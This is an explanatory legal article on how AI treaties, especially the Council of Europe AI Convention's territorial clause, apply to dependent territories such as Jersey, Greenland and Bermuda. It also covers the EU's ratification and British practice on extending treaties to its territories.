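# How AI treaties apply to dependent territories, and where they leave gaps

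## What dependent territories are and how a treaty comes to cover them

A dependent territory has its own laws or government, but a state is responsible for its foreign relations. Jersey, the Cayman Islands, Greenland and Hong Kong all fit this definition. Each writes much of its own law on companies, tax and crime, while the United Kingdom, Denmark or China is responsible for its foreign relations. The government that agrees to a treaty is therefore often not the one that makes the territory's laws, and a treaty the state has ratified may or may not apply to the territory.

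Suppose Britain ratifies a treaty that requires every party to license the training of large AI models, and a company then trains one in a data centre in the Cayman Islands. Britain probably wouldn't have to ensure that the company has a licence unless it had taken a separate step to bring the islands under the treaty. If the data centre were in Greenland, Denmark's ratification of a treaty with identical text would probably cover it from the start. The one binding international convention on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, has its own clause on territory. Most treaties have no such clause, so the starting point for them is a single sentence of general treaty law.

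### What makes a territory dependent

The British foreign ministry set out the legal position of the fourteen British Overseas Territories, which include Bermuda and Gibraltar, in evidence to a parliamentary committee, and Bernews' *FCO On Sovereignty, Economy, SSM & More* (2018) printed the main points. The territories are largely self-governing and under British sovereignty, but they are not constitutionally part of the United Kingdom. Because they are not sovereign, they have no international legal personality of their own. This means they cannot hold treaty rights or duties, so a treaty duty that concerns Bermuda falls on the United Kingdom.

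Guidance from the same ministry, now the FCDO, allows an exception if the UK government expressly authorises a territory to join a treaty itself, which is known as entrustment. According to the government's *UK Treaties* page, the same rule applies to the Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man), which belong to the Crown but are neither part of the United Kingdom nor Overseas Territories.

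Dependent territories differ widely in who is there to carry out a treaty. Bermuda governs itself through an elected parliament, so a treaty that requires new law there depends on that parliament's cooperation or London's willingness to override it. Heard Island and McDonald Islands, an Australian possession in the southern Indian Ocean, are uninhabited, so Australia can legislate for them without local consent. The Sovereign Base Areas in Cyprus are military bases on land that Britain kept when Cyprus became independent. The Falkland Islands are disputed territory, governed by Britain and claimed by Argentina. Some territories fit more than one of these categories. The British Indian Ocean Territory, for example, has a military base, and Mauritius has long claimed the islands.

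Governments already sort their territories along such lines when they join treaties. The ICSID Convention, which created the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states, covers every territory of a party unless the party excludes it. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal's *Symposium on the VCLT, ILC and Investor-State Disputes*, Britain excluded the British Indian Ocean Territory, the Pitcairn Islands, the British Antarctic Territory, the Cyprus bases and the New Hebrides (now independent as Vanuatu), and New Zealand excluded the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau. Australia chose differently in its trade agreement with India. Levy and Paoletta (2025), in *International Law Perspectives Regarding Territorial and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, quote the clause, which excludes all of Australia's external territories except six that it names,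 including Christmas Island and the uninhabited Heard Island. That leaves out only the Australian Antarctic Territory. Omitting a nearly empty island does little harm to an investment treaty, but the harm to an AI treaty would depend on what somebody could build there.

### The steps by which a state joins

Signature shows that a government accepts a treaty's text and intends to consider joining, but for most multilateral treaties it does not yet bind the state. Ratification is the later act by which the state takes on the treaty's duties. A declaration is a written statement that a state makes when it joins or afterwards, for instance to name the places its ratification covers. Extension is the formal act by which a state applies a treaty it has ratified to a dependent territory. The depositary, very often the Secretary-General of the United Nations, keeps the treaty and receives these documents.

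A state can extend a treaty to a dependent territory when it ratifies the treaty or long afterwards. Britain joined the 1958 New York Convention, on the enforcement of foreign arbitral awards, in 1975. It extended the convention to the British Virgin Islands in February 2014, with effect from May of that year.

### Article 29 and its exception

The general law on which territory a treaty covers is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and which came into force on 27 January 1980 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). Costelloe (2016), in *Treaty Succession in Annexed Territory*, quotes Article 29: "unless a different intention appears from the treaty or is otherwise established ...". Costelloe also finds wide agreement that the article reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined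 the Vienna Convention.

Without the exception, the rule would seem to settle whether a treaty covers the Cayman data centre. Hill (2023), in *Territorial Application*, defines a state's territory as its metropolitan territory and any other land under its sovereignty, "but practice varies". According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, a state likewise joins a treaty on behalf of all its territories.

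The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Vienna Convention, did not name dependent territories in the rule. It had worked from an early draft with one article on metropolitan territory and another on dependent territories, but the final text has neither. In its commentary to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* of 1966, the Commission explained that "entire territory" includes all the land, territorial waters and air space of a state. It had considered the phrase "all the territory or territories for which the parties are internationally responsible", which would have referred plainly to dependencies, but dropped it to avoid any association with the colonial clause, the type of treaty article that lets a party exclude its dependent territories.

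Doehring (1967), in *The Scope of the Territorial Application of Treaties*, thought this was a mistake. He found the word "entire" unclear, and he pointed out that, on the generally accepted view, treaties had never extended to dependent territories automatically, which was why colonial clauses existed. He preferred the wording "the entire territory under the jurisdiction of the parties". Later opinion has gone against his doubt about what "territory" includes, but he was right that the drafters had left the hard cases to the exception.

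The exception works in two ways. In the first, a different intention appears in the treaty itself, usually in a territorial clause, which is an article on where the treaty applies. These clauses come in several types, and the practical difference between them is what happens when a state joins without mentioning a territory.

| Clause in the treaty | Example | Effect if the state is silent about a territory |
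|---|---|---|
| Optional extension | Genocide Convention, 1948 | The treaty does not cover it |
| Optional exclusion | ICSID Convention | The treaty covers it |
| All territories | Convention on the International Right of Correction, 1953 | The treaty covers it, and the clause offers no opt-out |
| Territory's consent | Convention on Psychotropic Substances, 1971 | The treaty covers it, unless constitution or custom requires the territory's consent first |
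| No clause | Most treaties | Article 29 decides |

The last row describes the usual case. Doehring counted about 9,100 bilateral treaties on the UN's register and found a territorial clause of any type in nearly 650. Only about 130 dealt with dependent territories.

Where the treaty has no clause, a state can still argue that a different intention is "otherwise established". One government had asked the Commission for a second paragraph giving any state with distinct autonomous parts a right to declare which of them a treaty covers. The Commission refused because such a provision might raise as many problems as it solved, and added that the exception already supplied "the necessary flexibility". Governments have used that flexibility freely. Hill notes that since 1967 Britain has applied multilateral treaties only to its metropolitan territory unless it declares otherwise. Denmark told the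 UN in 2003 that its ratifications normally include Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Doehring had warned against reading the exception this way, because on ordinary principles one party's intention should not settle what a treaty means, but practice has gone the other way. The UN handbook accepts that a British ratification which refers only to the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland covers only that, so the default in Article 29 is reversed for British territories, and a treaty covers them only if Britain says it does.

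The dispute between Sanum Investments and Laos shows how unsettled the exception can be. Sanum, a Macao company, sued under a 1993 investment treaty between China and Laos, which the two states signed while Portugal still administered Macao. China took over in 1999. The arbitral tribunal found nothing in the treaty about whether it covered Macao. It gave little weight to Macao's own investment treaties with the Netherlands and Portugal, and held that Article 29 extended the Chinese treaty to Macao. Singapore's High Court then considered two government letters that the tribunal had not seen. It read them as an agreement between China and Laos that the treaty did not cover Macao, and so found that a different intention was established. In 2016 Singapore's Court of Appeal reversed that judgment and reached the same result as the tribunal. The arbitrators and judges agreed on the law throughout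 but disagreed about the evidence of intention, a question that a sentence in the treaty would have settled.

### Land, conduct and people

Lawyers use "territorial application" to mean several things. The abstract of Milanovic's *The spatial dimension* (2014), posted on the blog International Law Reporter in 2012, distinguishes the physical place where a state must perform its obligations from the treaty's binding effect for the state's sub-divisions. Article 29 deals with binding effect. It determines which land the treaty covers, and the Commission deliberately excluded states' conduct outside their own territory from it.

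Each treaty's substantive articles determine where the regulated conduct must happen. Costelloe gives the example of investment treaties, under which the host state's duties typically begin only once somebody has invested in its territory. A treaty may also regulate a single place, as the Antarctic Treaty does. Whom the state must regulate is a separate question, because a duty can cover a state's nationals, companies registered under its law or ships flying its flag, wherever they are.

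Treaties with the same territorial reach under Article 29 can leave very different gaps, depending on what they regulate. In the Cayman data centre example, Britain might not have extended the licensing treaty to the islands. If the treaty requires parties to license all training on their territory, Britain then has no duty to license training in the Cayman Islands. If it requires them to license all training by their companies, a London firm that rents the Cayman servers needs a licence, but a Cayman firm in the same data centre does not. If it covers any model sold on a party's market, a model trained in the Cayman Islands is covered once it goes on sale in London.

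Drafters can tie a state's duties to its territory, jurisdiction or control. Territory is the land, territorial sea and air space under the state's sovereignty. Levy and Paoletta note that it does not normally include the continental shelf or the exclusive economic zone, although India wrote both into its agreement with Australia. Jurisdiction is legal authority over a place or a person, and a state can have it well beyond its borders. Control is actual power, regardless of legal title. For example, the United States runs its naval base at Guantánamo Bay on land it leases from Cuba. A treaty that binds a state in any place under its "jurisdiction or control", the phrase in the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers more than one that refers only to territory.

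Even the meaning of "territory" is disputed. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian investors sued Russia under an investment treaty that protects only investments in the other state's territory. At least five tribunals agreed to hear the cases, reasoning that Russia in fact controlled the peninsula. But Costelloe reads the Commission's commentary as limiting Article 29 to land to which a state has legal title, and the Cambridge International Law Journal piece tends toward the same view. The commentary seems to support this reading, since it defines territory as what "constitute[s] the territory of the State" and does not mention occupation.

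### Binding the state and binding the company

A treaty binds states, but in Britain and its territories, as in many other legal systems, it does not by itself bind companies. An operator in the Cayman Islands must follow Cayman law. Once Britain extends the licensing treaty there, someone has to pass a local statute creating the licence, name an authority to issue it, and pay staff who can tell whether the operator is complying. If nobody does, the operator has broken no rule, but Britain is in breach and other parties may complain to London, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its internal law as an excuse.

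Conversely, a territory can copy a treaty's rules into its own law even if the treaty has not been extended to it. A company there may then face the same requirements as one in London. But the territory can repeal that law at any time, and no other state has a treaty right to object.

### How a territorial gap arises

The plainest gap arises when the responsible state never extends the treaty to the territory. In *Menzies v. Senegal*, one claimant was a British Virgin Islands company relying on Britain's investment treaty with Senegal. Britain and Senegal had not extended the treaty to the islands, and the tribunal declined to hear the case. The company lost protection because of this gap, whereas under an AI treaty the same gap would free a company from a duty. Such gaps are common. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal piece, only three of Britain's investment treaties cover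 any of its offshore territories, and all three extensions are for the Cayman Islands. Anyone can find such a gap by reading the treaty and the depositary's records.

When a treaty is extended to a territory without working local law to carry it out, the gap is harder to detect, because the depositary's records show the territory as covered. The territory may have no statute, or it may have one but no inspector who understands the subject. Small administrations are the most likely to have this problem, and the resources needed to carry out a treaty sometimes become clear only after it has been in force for a while.

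States may also dispute who is responsible for a territory, either because two of them claim it or because the state with legal title has lost control of it. In cases of lost control, the European Court of Human Rights has held that the state with title keeps some duties towards the people there. Milanović and Papić (2018) argue that this forces the court to rule on highly contentious questions of sovereignty and does very little for human rights in practice. An AI treaty with inspections would raise such questions sooner than a court case does, because inspectors need a government's permission to enter, and asking one claimant amounts to taking a side. Both claimants may well be parties to the treaty, each denying that the other has the right to admit inspectors.

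## The Council of Europe AI Convention and the territories it covers

The AI Convention comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its members drafted the text with the EU and eleven non-members, including the United States and Japan, according to the Council of Europe. Article 32 of the convention lets a party leave out almost any dependent territory. The EU's ratification, the only one on record by late October 2026, almost certainly leaves out Greenland, New Caledonia and Aruba. For now these gaps would have little effect, because the convention's duties are general and mostly do not cover the training of AI models.

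### What the convention requires, and of whom

The convention covers activities in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under most of its duties, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards ends such as privacy, equal treatment and accountability for harm (Council of Europe, 2024).

If a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who receives a benefit, the party must ensure that somebody assesses the risk to claimants' rights, that a refused claimant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that the claimant can complain to an authority. It must also give an independent body the powers and expertise to oversee compliance, and it must report to the other parties within two years of joining. The convention does not require licences, limit computing power or provide for foreign inspectors.

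The drafters deliberately kept the duties general. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to a 2020 feasibility study that proposed a framework convention as one option. Such a treaty sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in carrying them out. The study gave three reasons for it: detailed duties might be premature, more states would join a looser treaty, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova doubts that general wording makes the duties weak, since human rights law can give them content, but she notes that that law is not yet precise about AI.

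A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare under Article 3(1)(b) how it will do so. It can apply the substantive duties in Chapters II to VI or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have chosen to apply the chapters, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A party can change its choice at any time. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and finds that the level of protection fell when the final text regulated companies only indirectly. Article 3 does not require a party to make the same choice everywhere, so a state could perhaps apply the chapters at home and lighter measures in a dependent territory.

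Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Article 3(3) also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For a data centre in a dependent territory, the research exclusion may matter more than the territorial clause. If a company trained a large model in the Cayman Islands, the convention would mostly not apply to the training, even if Britain had extended it there. It would start to apply once the company made the model available.

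### Article 32, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, a state or the EU may "specify the territory or territories to which this Convention shall apply" when it signs or ratifies. The full clause, reprinted in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), has no rule for a party that specifies nothing, so Article 29 of the Vienna Convention applies. The Convention would probably cover Greenland if Denmark ratified it without mentioning territory, but a British ratification in the name of the United Kingdom alone would exclude every dependent territory.

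The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) puts one limit on this freedom: a party that excluded part of its territory "without valid reason" would be acting against the convention's object and purpose. Its examples of a valid reason are a different legal status and a different legal system in the matters the convention covers, and dependent territories almost by definition have one or both. The limit might stop a government from excluding an ordinary province, but it would hardly stop Britain from excluding Jersey. It may not even stop a state that sets up a special zone with its own AI rules and then gives those rules as the reason for excluding it.

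Enforcement of the limit would be weak in any case. The report is an aid to interpretation, and the convention sets up no court. The Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat, can discuss the effects of a declaration and make recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

Article 32 also gives states a way around the ban on reservations, which are statements a state makes to exclude or change a treaty duty for itself. Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states. Britain could not ratify the convention and opt out of the duty to provide remedies, but it could choose not to apply the convention to Bermuda at all.

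Paragraph 2 lets a party extend the convention later to "any other territory" by sending a declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the depositary. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, this means dependent territories and any others on whose behalf the party may give undertakings. No other party has to agree, and the party has no deadline for an extension and no duty to consider one. An extension takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the declaration was received, so a declaration received on 10 March takes effect on 1 July.

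Paragraph 3 lets the party withdraw a declaration for any territory named in it, on the same timetable and without giving reasons. The convention could therefore stop applying to a territory within about four months, much less time than it would take to build a large data centre there. But if a territory is covered under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention only because the party made no declaration about it, the party would apparently have to denounce the whole AI Convention to remove it. A government that wants to be able to withdraw territories individually has a reason to name them from the start.

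### One ratification of the five required

The convention is not yet in force, although some web pages give a date in 2025. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed no other ratification among the 21 signatories (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania, the newest signatory, signed in June (Council of Europe, 2026).

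The EU is not a state, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU does not expect its own members to join, so those three would have to come from the Council's nineteen other member states. Fifteen of them have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The remaining ratification could come from any signatory, such as Canada or Japan. If all four missing ratifications were made in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

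### Where the EU's ratification applies

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) contains the two declarations the EU made when it ratified the convention, one on territory and one on private actors. The territorial declaration applies the convention, "with regard to the competence of the Union", wherever the EU Treaties apply under Article 52 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and Article 355 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), but it names no territory. Article 52 lists the member states and refers to Article 355 for the details.

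Article 355 sorts the outlying territories into groups. Nine are outermost regions: Réunion, Guadeloupe, Martinique, Mayotte, French Guiana, Saint-Martin, the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands. EU law applies fully there, apart from adjustments for their remoteness. Thirteen Danish, French and Dutch territories are overseas countries and territories, which are only associated with the EU, under a separate part of the TFEU. In 1992 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about French Polynesia, that the general treaty rules do not apply to this group without an express reference. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains no such reference. Article 355 has separate provisions for the Faroe Islands and the British bases in Cyprus.

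| Territory | Responsible state | Position under Article 355 | Does the EU's ratification cover it? | Does the AI Act apply to a system sold and used only there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Réunion | France | Outermost region | Yes | Yes |
| Canary Islands | Spain | Outermost region | Yes | Yes |
| Greenland | Denmark | Overseas country or territory, associated with the EU | Almost certainly not | No |
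| New Caledonia | France | Overseas country or territory, associated with the EU | Almost certainly not | No |
| Aruba | Netherlands | Overseas country or territory, associated with the EU | Almost certainly not | No |
| Faroe Islands | Denmark | EU Treaties do not apply | No | No |
| Akrotiri and Dhekelia (Cyprus bases) | United Kingdom | EU Treaties apply only as far as a protocol on the bases requires | Probably not | Probably not |

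The wording of the declaration leaves doubt about whether the convention covers Greenland, New Caledonia and Aruba, which a list of territories would have removed. The rules on association are part of the EU Treaties, so a lawyer could argue that the Treaties apply in Greenland "under the conditions" of Article 355. This reading is weak because the Council of the European Union decided that the EU will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. If the convention covered Greenland, the EU would have taken on duties there without rules to perform them.

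A territory's status under Article 355 does not always match its status under its state's constitution. Bonaire, Saba and Sint Eustatius have been part of the Netherlands proper since 2010, but Article 355 still treats them as overseas countries and territories, so the EU's ratification almost certainly leaves them out. On the Caribbean island of Saint Martin, the northern half is French and an outermost region, while the southern half, Sint Maarten, is Dutch and only associated with the EU. The AI Act therefore covers an employer who screens job applicants with AI in the north but not one who does so in the south.

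Territories can also change groups. Under Article 355(6), the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government, can move a Danish, French or Dutch territory at the request of the state concerned. Saint-Barthélemy stopped being an outermost region in 2012, and Mayotte became one in 2014. The EU's declaration refers to the treaties and does not list territories. A future move would therefore probably change where the AI Convention applies without a new declaration under Article 32, and the depositary's records would not show the change.

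The declaration on private actors narrows the practical effect of these gaps. In it, the EU undertakes to apply Chapters II to VI, through the AI Act, to private actors that market, make available or use AI systems in the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the AI Act applies to systems placed on the market, put into service or used in the EU, so the Act covers a system sold or used there even if a company built it elsewhere.

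If a company in Nouméa, the capital of New Caledonia, sells software for ranking job applicants to an employer in Lyon, the AI Act applies. The Act also applies if the company runs the software in Nouméa and the Lyon employer uses the rankings. If the customer is an employer in Nouméa, neither the Act nor the EU's undertaking under the convention applies, so applicants there lose whatever protection the two would have given. This gap does not allow the company to sell unregulated AI in Europe.

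The declaration on private actors does not cover public bodies. If Greenland's government used an AI system to assess taxes, the EU's ratification would not apply to that use, and only Denmark could bring it under the convention.

### Whether member states can join for territories outside EU law

No EU member state has signed the convention. According to the preamble of the Council's decision, the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that the EU has exclusive power to conclude it, so "only the Union should become a party". The European Commission bases this exclusive power on Article 3(2) TFEU, which covers international agreements that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope.

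That argument does not apply to Greenland. The common rules are the AI Act and related EU laws, which do not cover Greenland, so a Danish ratification limited to Greenland could hardly affect them. The Court of Justice accepted a similar point in its 1979 opinion on an international rubber agreement. It held that member states could take part on account of dependent territories outside Community law, because they did so as the states responsible for those territories and not as members of the Community. In fisheries, the EU has exclusive power over the conservation of fish stocks, yet Denmark belongs to the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization for Greenland and the Faroe Islands, and France for Saint Pierre and Miquelon, alongside the EU.

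The AI Convention leaves room for the same arrangement. Article 30 opens it to every member state of the Council of Europe, and nothing in Article 32 requires a state to include its metropolitan territory. Denmark could specify only Greenland and the Faroe Islands, and the EU's exclusive power would be a defensible reason for leaving out Denmark itself. As Article 30 is worded, such a ratification would count towards the three ratifications required from member states.

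So Denmark, France and the Netherlands can probably join for these territories, but none has done so, and the Council's decision contains no procedure for it. Under the decision, however, the Commission should propose that member states be allowed to accede alongside the EU if the EU cannot get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member. The purpose is to secure the EU's voting strength, but a state that joined this way could also use Article 32 to bring in its territories.

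### Ukraine's occupied land and Britain's signature

Ukraine used Article 32 differently, declaring when it signed in May 2025 that the convention will not apply to the territory that Russia occupies. According to the text in the Treaty Database, the exclusion lasts until Russia's aggression has completely ended, Ukraine has restored its territorial integrity and regained full control of its border, and constitutional order has returned to the occupied territory. All of these conditions must be met, so a ceasefire alone would not end the exclusion.

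The land remains Ukrainian in law, and Ukraine excludes it because it has lost control there, not because the land has a separate status. The Explanatory Report does not list lost control as a valid reason for exclusion, but its list is only illustrative, and Ukraine cannot supervise, for example, a welfare office in Donetsk. The declaration spares Ukraine duties it could not perform, but it also means that no state owes the convention's duties there. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022 and took no part in the drafting, so it could join only if invited, with the consent of every existing party. The EU has a comparable gap in northern Cyprus, where a protocol to Cyprus's accession treaty suspends EU law because the Cypriot government has no effective control. The EU's territorial declaration covers that protocol only through the words "inter alia" before its reference to Article 355.

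Britain signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the first day it was open for signature. The government said it would work with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities to implement it. As of October 2026, the Treaty Database listed neither a ratification nor a declaration from Britain. Paragraph 1 lets a state wait until it ratifies to make a declaration, so the lack of one is weak evidence of Britain's plans for its territories. It is also unclear which option Britain will choose for companies under Article 3(1)(b).

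If Britain ratifies for the United Kingdom alone, its dependent territories' separate legal systems are the valid reason for leaving them out. Britain could then add them one at a time under paragraph 2, normally after consulting their governments. The EU's ratification does not cover any of these territories either, except possibly the Cyprus bases, to the extent that EU law still applies there. Before Britain left the EU, Article 355 would have brought in Gibraltar.

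### What a gap would cost

If Britain ratified for the United Kingdom alone, a benefit claimant in Bermuda would lack some of the convention's protections. Britain would have no duty under the convention to ensure that the welfare office documented its AI system, that claimants could obtain the information they need to contest a decision, or that an independent body oversaw the office. Britain would also not have to report on Bermuda to the other parties. The claimant would still keep every right that other treaties and Bermudian law already give. Article 4 of the convention refers to existing human rights obligations, and the Council of Europe's commentary describes the chapter on remedies as applying existing legal frameworks to AI.

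A company would gain very little from the same gap. Where the convention applies, a party can choose "other appropriate measures" for private actors and largely decides how strict they are. A developer seems unlikely to move to an island outside the convention to escape such loose duties, especially as the convention mostly leaves out development.

The EU's associated territories lose more from the absence of the AI Act than from the absence of the convention. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) describes the convention as an international baseline and EU law as the higher and more detailed standard. The Parliament's two rapporteurs add that the AI Act explicitly requires that humans be able to oversee high-risk systems, while the convention does not. Extending the convention to New Caledonia would therefore not give people in Nouméa the same protection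 as people in Lyon. New Caledonia or France would have to legislate for that.

Article 33, the convention's clause for federal states, could leave a wider gap than Article 32. It lets a federal state limit its duties to fit its constitution, as long as the convention applies to the central government. On matters that its constituent states control, the central government only has to send those states the provisions with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified on these terms, a state agency in California could fall outside the binding duties. California has many times more people than all the territories in the table combined.

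The territorial gaps would become serious if states reused Article 32 in a stricter treaty, and this is a realistic prospect. The convention's preamble foresees further instruments on specific AI issues. According to the Explanatory Report, the final clauses largely follow a model that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted in 2017 for all its conventions and protocols, so Article 32 was not designed for AI. If a later protocol required parties to license the training of large AI models and its drafters copied Article 32, a party could ratify for its metropolitan territory and leave out a dependent territory with cheap power and its own company law. It could give the territory's separate legal system as its valid reason.

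## The British territories: extension on request

Britain could leave a dependent territory out of an AI treaty without a clause like Article 32, because its ratifications cover only the territories it names. It normally names a territory only if that territory's government has asked. In most cases Britain could legally override a reluctant government, but it has seldom wanted to. A strict AI treaty would therefore probably take effect in these territories well after it did in the United Kingdom, and it might never take effect in some of them.

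### How Britain reversed the default

Until 1950, a British ratification covered Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man unless Britain stated otherwise. The Foreign Office ended this on 16 October 1950 with its Circular No. 118, known as the Bevin Declaration after the foreign secretary who signed it. Since then, according to the Government of Jersey's *Treaties* page, Britain has extended treaties to the island only at the request of the island's government.

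The colonies followed from 1967. Britain stopped pressing for territorial clauses in forums where it expected opposition, such as the United Nations, and relied instead on the wording of its own ratifications. It still supported the clauses in the Council of Europe. At first the ratifications referred generally to territories under British sovereignty, but some territories wanted a treaty and others did not, so officials began to name each one.

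In 1985 the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, John Freeland, explained the legal basis to colleagues in a confidential circular, *The Application of Treaties to United Kingdom Dependent Territories*. He accepted that Britain had to establish a "different intention" to avoid the default in Article 29, but thought a state could do this through statements made when negotiating, signing or ratifying a treaty, or even through its general practice. He concluded, with some doubt, that there were "at the lowest, respectable grounds" for arguing that Britain's practice was enough.

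Britain had notified all other governments of the 1950 change, and its lawyers considered a similar declaration for the remaining territories. They decided against it because, if another state challenged the declaration, Britain would be in a weaker position than if it had never made one. Without a declaration, it could point to 17 years of consistent practice that nobody had challenged. To keep the practice consistent, one legal adviser would check the territorial wording of every draft ratification for a six-month trial period.

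This caution seems to have worked. In 2014, British officials wrote in notes attached to the UK Government's *Government response to the Justice Select Committee's report* that other states had agreed to the practice and that the UN Secretary-General regarded it as establishing a different intention. But the practice works only where a treaty leaves room for it. If an AI treaty stated that it covered every territory for which a party is responsible, Britain could hardly rely on its past practice to show otherwise.

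### The procedure today

Guidance that the FCDO issued in November 2022 describes how a treaty reaches an Overseas Territory:

1. The lead department, which is the ministry responsible for the treaty's subject, writes a consultation paper. It must assume that readers know nothing about the subject, and explain what the treaty would require of the territory and what that might cost.
2. The department sends the paper to the territory's governor, with a deadline that is normally at least four weeks away. It may not treat silence as consent.
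3. A territory that wants the treaty returns a table of the local laws and other measures that meet each requirement, often article by article. Its attorney general's office confirms that they are sufficient. The territory can also propose reservations if the treaty permits them.
4. The lead department checks the table, either in detail or more lightly. Local law does not have to match British law.
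5. The territory makes a formal request, for example in a letter signed by the governor.
6. The FCDO sends a notice of extension to the depositary. The other parties do not have to agree unless the treaty requires it.

If a territory requests extension after Britain has ratified, the department should usually finish its check within four weeks, and the FCDO should usually send the notice within another four. The Crown Dependencies have a similar procedure under the Ministry of Justice, which recommends at least six weeks for consultation and adds a two-week review. The official stages after a request should therefore take about eight weeks for Bermuda and ten for Jersey. These figures exclude the time a territory needs to pass a law, which no rule limits.

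The Overseas Territories have about 270,000 people in total, and their governments have to consider several treaties a year. Pitcairn has about 50 residents and an island council that deals only with internal affairs. These administrations would have to fit a consultation paper on licensing AI training around all their other work, and the FCDO advises departments on how urgently to present each treaty.

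Checking local law first makes it less likely that a treaty will apply to a territory before anyone there can carry it out. But the treaty does not cover the territory until the law is ready. Britain has a legal reason to prefer waiting, because it is responsible for a breach in a territory only if the treaty applies there.

### Local consent and London's power

Under the FCDO's guidance, Britain cannot force a treaty on the Overseas Territories. Departments can explain why a treaty matters and encourage a territory to request its extension, as they do on tax and transparency. Once Britain has extended the treaty, however, it is ultimately responsible for ensuring that the treaty's obligations are met.

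The "No" is better understood as government policy than as a legal rule. International law does not require Britain to wait for a territory's request unless the treaty itself does, and the same guidance describes a treaty's territorial extent as a domestic decision. A 2012 government White Paper claimed that Parliament has "unlimited power to legislate for the Territories" (reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The UK can unambiguously legislate for the Crown Dependencies and Overseas Territories*, 2016). Ministers can often legislate by Order in Council, without a new Act, as they did on chemical weapons in 2005. In 2018 Parliament told ministers to prepare an order that would require public registers of company owners in the Overseas Territories.

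The limits of Britain's power over the Crown Dependencies are more contested, but a threat to use it has worked at least once. In 1992 Britain threatened to legislate for the Isle of Man, whose law on sexual offences did not meet Britain's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Manx parliament then changed the law itself, according to IFC Review's *Can the UK legislate for the CDs*.

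That case concerned a treaty that already applied to the island. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) considered the same situation in an internal paper, *Extension of International Agreements to Dependent Territories* (1989). If a territory did not comply with an agreement, London could make it do so, usually through the governor and in a few cases through an Act of Parliament. The FCO acknowledged that the government had often been reluctant to impose sanctions on local administrations. If a territory was unable to comply, Britain could help it or denounce the agreement for that territory, which would be "a most unusual step". The paper concluded that Britain needed both the legal powers and the political will.

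Britain has much less reason to act before a treaty has been extended to a territory. If Bermuda never requests an AI treaty, Britain breaches no obligation by leaving the territory out, and overriding Bermuda's elected parliament would be politically damaging. Ministers would probably wait for a request unless other states pressed Britain to act or the treaty required it to include all its territories.

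### The dispute over the Fisheries Act

A permissive extent clause lets the government extend parts of an Act of Parliament to a territory later, by Order in Council. This can be convenient for a small legislature, which can adopt British provisions with local changes instead of drafting a whole law. Under government guidance, departments should get a Crown Dependency's agreement before putting such a clause in a bill, except in exceptional circumstances.

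In October 2020 ministers added a clause to the Fisheries Bill that allowed the UK government to apply fisheries rules in the islands to meet international obligations. Jersey and Guernsey had not consented, although the Isle of Man was content. In a letter printed in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fisheries Bill* (2020), the minister, Lord Gardiner, defended the clause as a last resort. He argued that if boats from one island broke international law on illegal fishing, other countries might ban fish exports from the United Kingdom and all three dependencies, because the islands' boats are registered as British vessels.

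Gardiner conceded that the government had no specific problem in mind, and the committee replied that ministers should seek powers only when they expect to use them. It found that the clause "undermines the domestic autonomy of the Crown Dependencies" and recommended making their consent a condition of its use. Parliament nevertheless passed the Act with a clause that the Channel Islands still opposed.

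It is unclear whether the UK government could use the clause against the Crown Dependencies' wishes. Under Jersey law, an Order in Council takes effect only if the chief minister proposes it and the island's parliament, the States Assembly, approves it, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Outrage as UK tries to take control of fishing rights in Jersey*. Guernsey's external relations minister, Jonathan Le Tocq, told the inquiry behind the House of Commons Justice Committee's *The constitutional relationship with the Crown Dependencies* (2024) that there were "huge risks" that his parliament would refuse to register the legislation. The committee called the clause a serious interference in constitutional principles for short-term political reasons, while the Ministry of Justice maintained that it was legitimate.

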